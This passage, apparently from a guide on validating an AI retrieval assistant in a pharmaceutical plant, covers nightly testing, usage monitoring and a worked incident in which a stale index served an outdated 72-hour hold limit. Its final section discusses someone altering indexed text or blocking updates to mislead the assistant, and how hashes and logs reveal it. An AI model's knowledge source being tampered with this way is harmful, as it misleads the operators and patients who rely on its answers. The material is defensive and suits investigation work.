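A short nightly test complements the full test but does not replace it. With 30 questions on different procedures, a fault that affects 10% of procedures will cause at least one failure on 96% of nights, but a fault that affects 1% will do so on only 26%.

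The plant also has to watch how people use the assistant. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend tracking overrides, edits, rejected outputs and escalations. Overrides might fall because the answers have improved or because reviewers have stopped checking them, and only the decision test can show which. PIC/S's draft also calls for monitoring whether inputs still match the tested use. If supervisors begin asking whether a batch can be released, they are using the assistant for a purpose that was not tested.

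The plant should split the figures by site, product and document type to catch errors confined to one group, as happened when the deviation classifier under-rated one site. Participants in MHRA's workshop recommended setting acceptable error levels in advance. For example, the plant might decide to stop using the assistant for a document after one confirmed answer from a revision that was not in force on the date in question, and to investigate if refusals double.

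### From a wrong answer to Batch A

Suppose that on 20 April 2026 a trainer notices the assistant giving 72 hours for a hold that took place in April. The release message for revision 7 failed in March, so the index never received the new passages or the end date of revision 6. Someone had switched off the nightly comparison with the register during a software upgrade, and this plant has not yet added the lookup of cited revisions. The plant might respond as follows:

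1. **Freeze the index.** The administrator stops all updates and saves copies of the index, register, manifest and logs before anyone repairs them. An update could correct the answer and erase the evidence. Staff go back to the document management system in the meantime.
2. **Find the answers.** A search of the log finds 64 answers since 1 April that had the old hold-time passage in the prompt, whether or not they cited it. Of these, 38 concerned holds before 1 April and were right. The other 26 were wrong.
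3. **Trace the decisions.** Nine of the 26 concerned actual holds. Six holds were under 48 hours, so the finding stands. One lasted 80 hours, and the plant had recorded it as 8 hours over the limit instead of 32, so its classification may be too low. Batch A, at 60 hours, and another batch, at 51 hours, have no deviation on record.
4. **Search the batch records as well.** The log covers only people who asked the assistant. A search for every hold over 48 hours since 1 April with no deviation finds a further batch, whose supervisor had heard "72 hours" from a colleague.
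5. **Reassess the batches.** The quality unit opens a deviation for Batch A, 12 hours over the limit, and tells the Qualified Person. If the batch is still in the warehouse, it stays there while experts review the bacterial counts and the state of the active ingredient. If it has shipped, the company has to consider a recall. The data behind the old 72-hour limit may support the batch, but only if the reason for shortening the limit does not undermine them.
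6. **Correct the cause.** The plant loads revision 7, turns the nightly comparison back on and adds an alarm for unconfirmed release messages. It also checks every other revision released while the comparison was off, because the same fault may have affected them.
7. **Retest.** The tester blocks a release message in the test copy to see whether the alarm works, then repeats the retrieval tests with new questions. The quality unit approves the results before the assistant goes back into use.

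The 17 remaining wrong answers were for training and planning. They still need follow-up because someone may have scheduled a 60-hour hold for next week.

### A late update or tampering

The same wrong answer could have come from someone who changed 48 to 72 in revision 7. The saved copies should help the plant tell the two apart:

| Evidence | Late update | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the saved prompt | Revision 6, with its approved hash | Labelled revision 7, with a hash that matches no approved passage |
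| Revision 7 in the index | Missing | Present, with the wrong limit |
| Write log | A failed or delayed release message | An edit outside the release process, or a gap in the log |
| Other procedures | Often affected, if released in the same period | Usually unaffected |
| First wrong answer | On or after 1 April | After the edit |
| Rebuilding from the approved files | Corrects the answer | Corrects it, unless someone altered the files too |

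If the text was altered, the plant has to search for affected answers by the passage's hash rather than its revision number. The altered passage is labeled revision 7, so a search for answers based on revision 6 would miss the answer about Batch A. The period to examine also starts earlier, when the plant last verified the passage, because there may have been wrong answers before the first one anyone noticed.

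The investigation also covers more than one procedure, because whoever made the edit could have changed anything else that the account had permission to write to. The plant should suspend that account, have someone other than the index administrators examine the copies, and compare the log with the hashes stored outside the system. A mismatched hash shows that the text changed, but not who changed it or why. An administrator trying to repair a badly extracted table could cause the same mismatch as a supervisor who wanted the old limit back.

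A matching hash does not rule out intent either. Someone could keep the 72-hour limit in use without altering any text, by blocking the release message for revision 7 so that the genuine revision 6 is not replaced. For Batch A, the plant therefore also has to find out why the message failed, who switched off the nightly comparison, and whether anyone involved had a reason to avoid a deviation.
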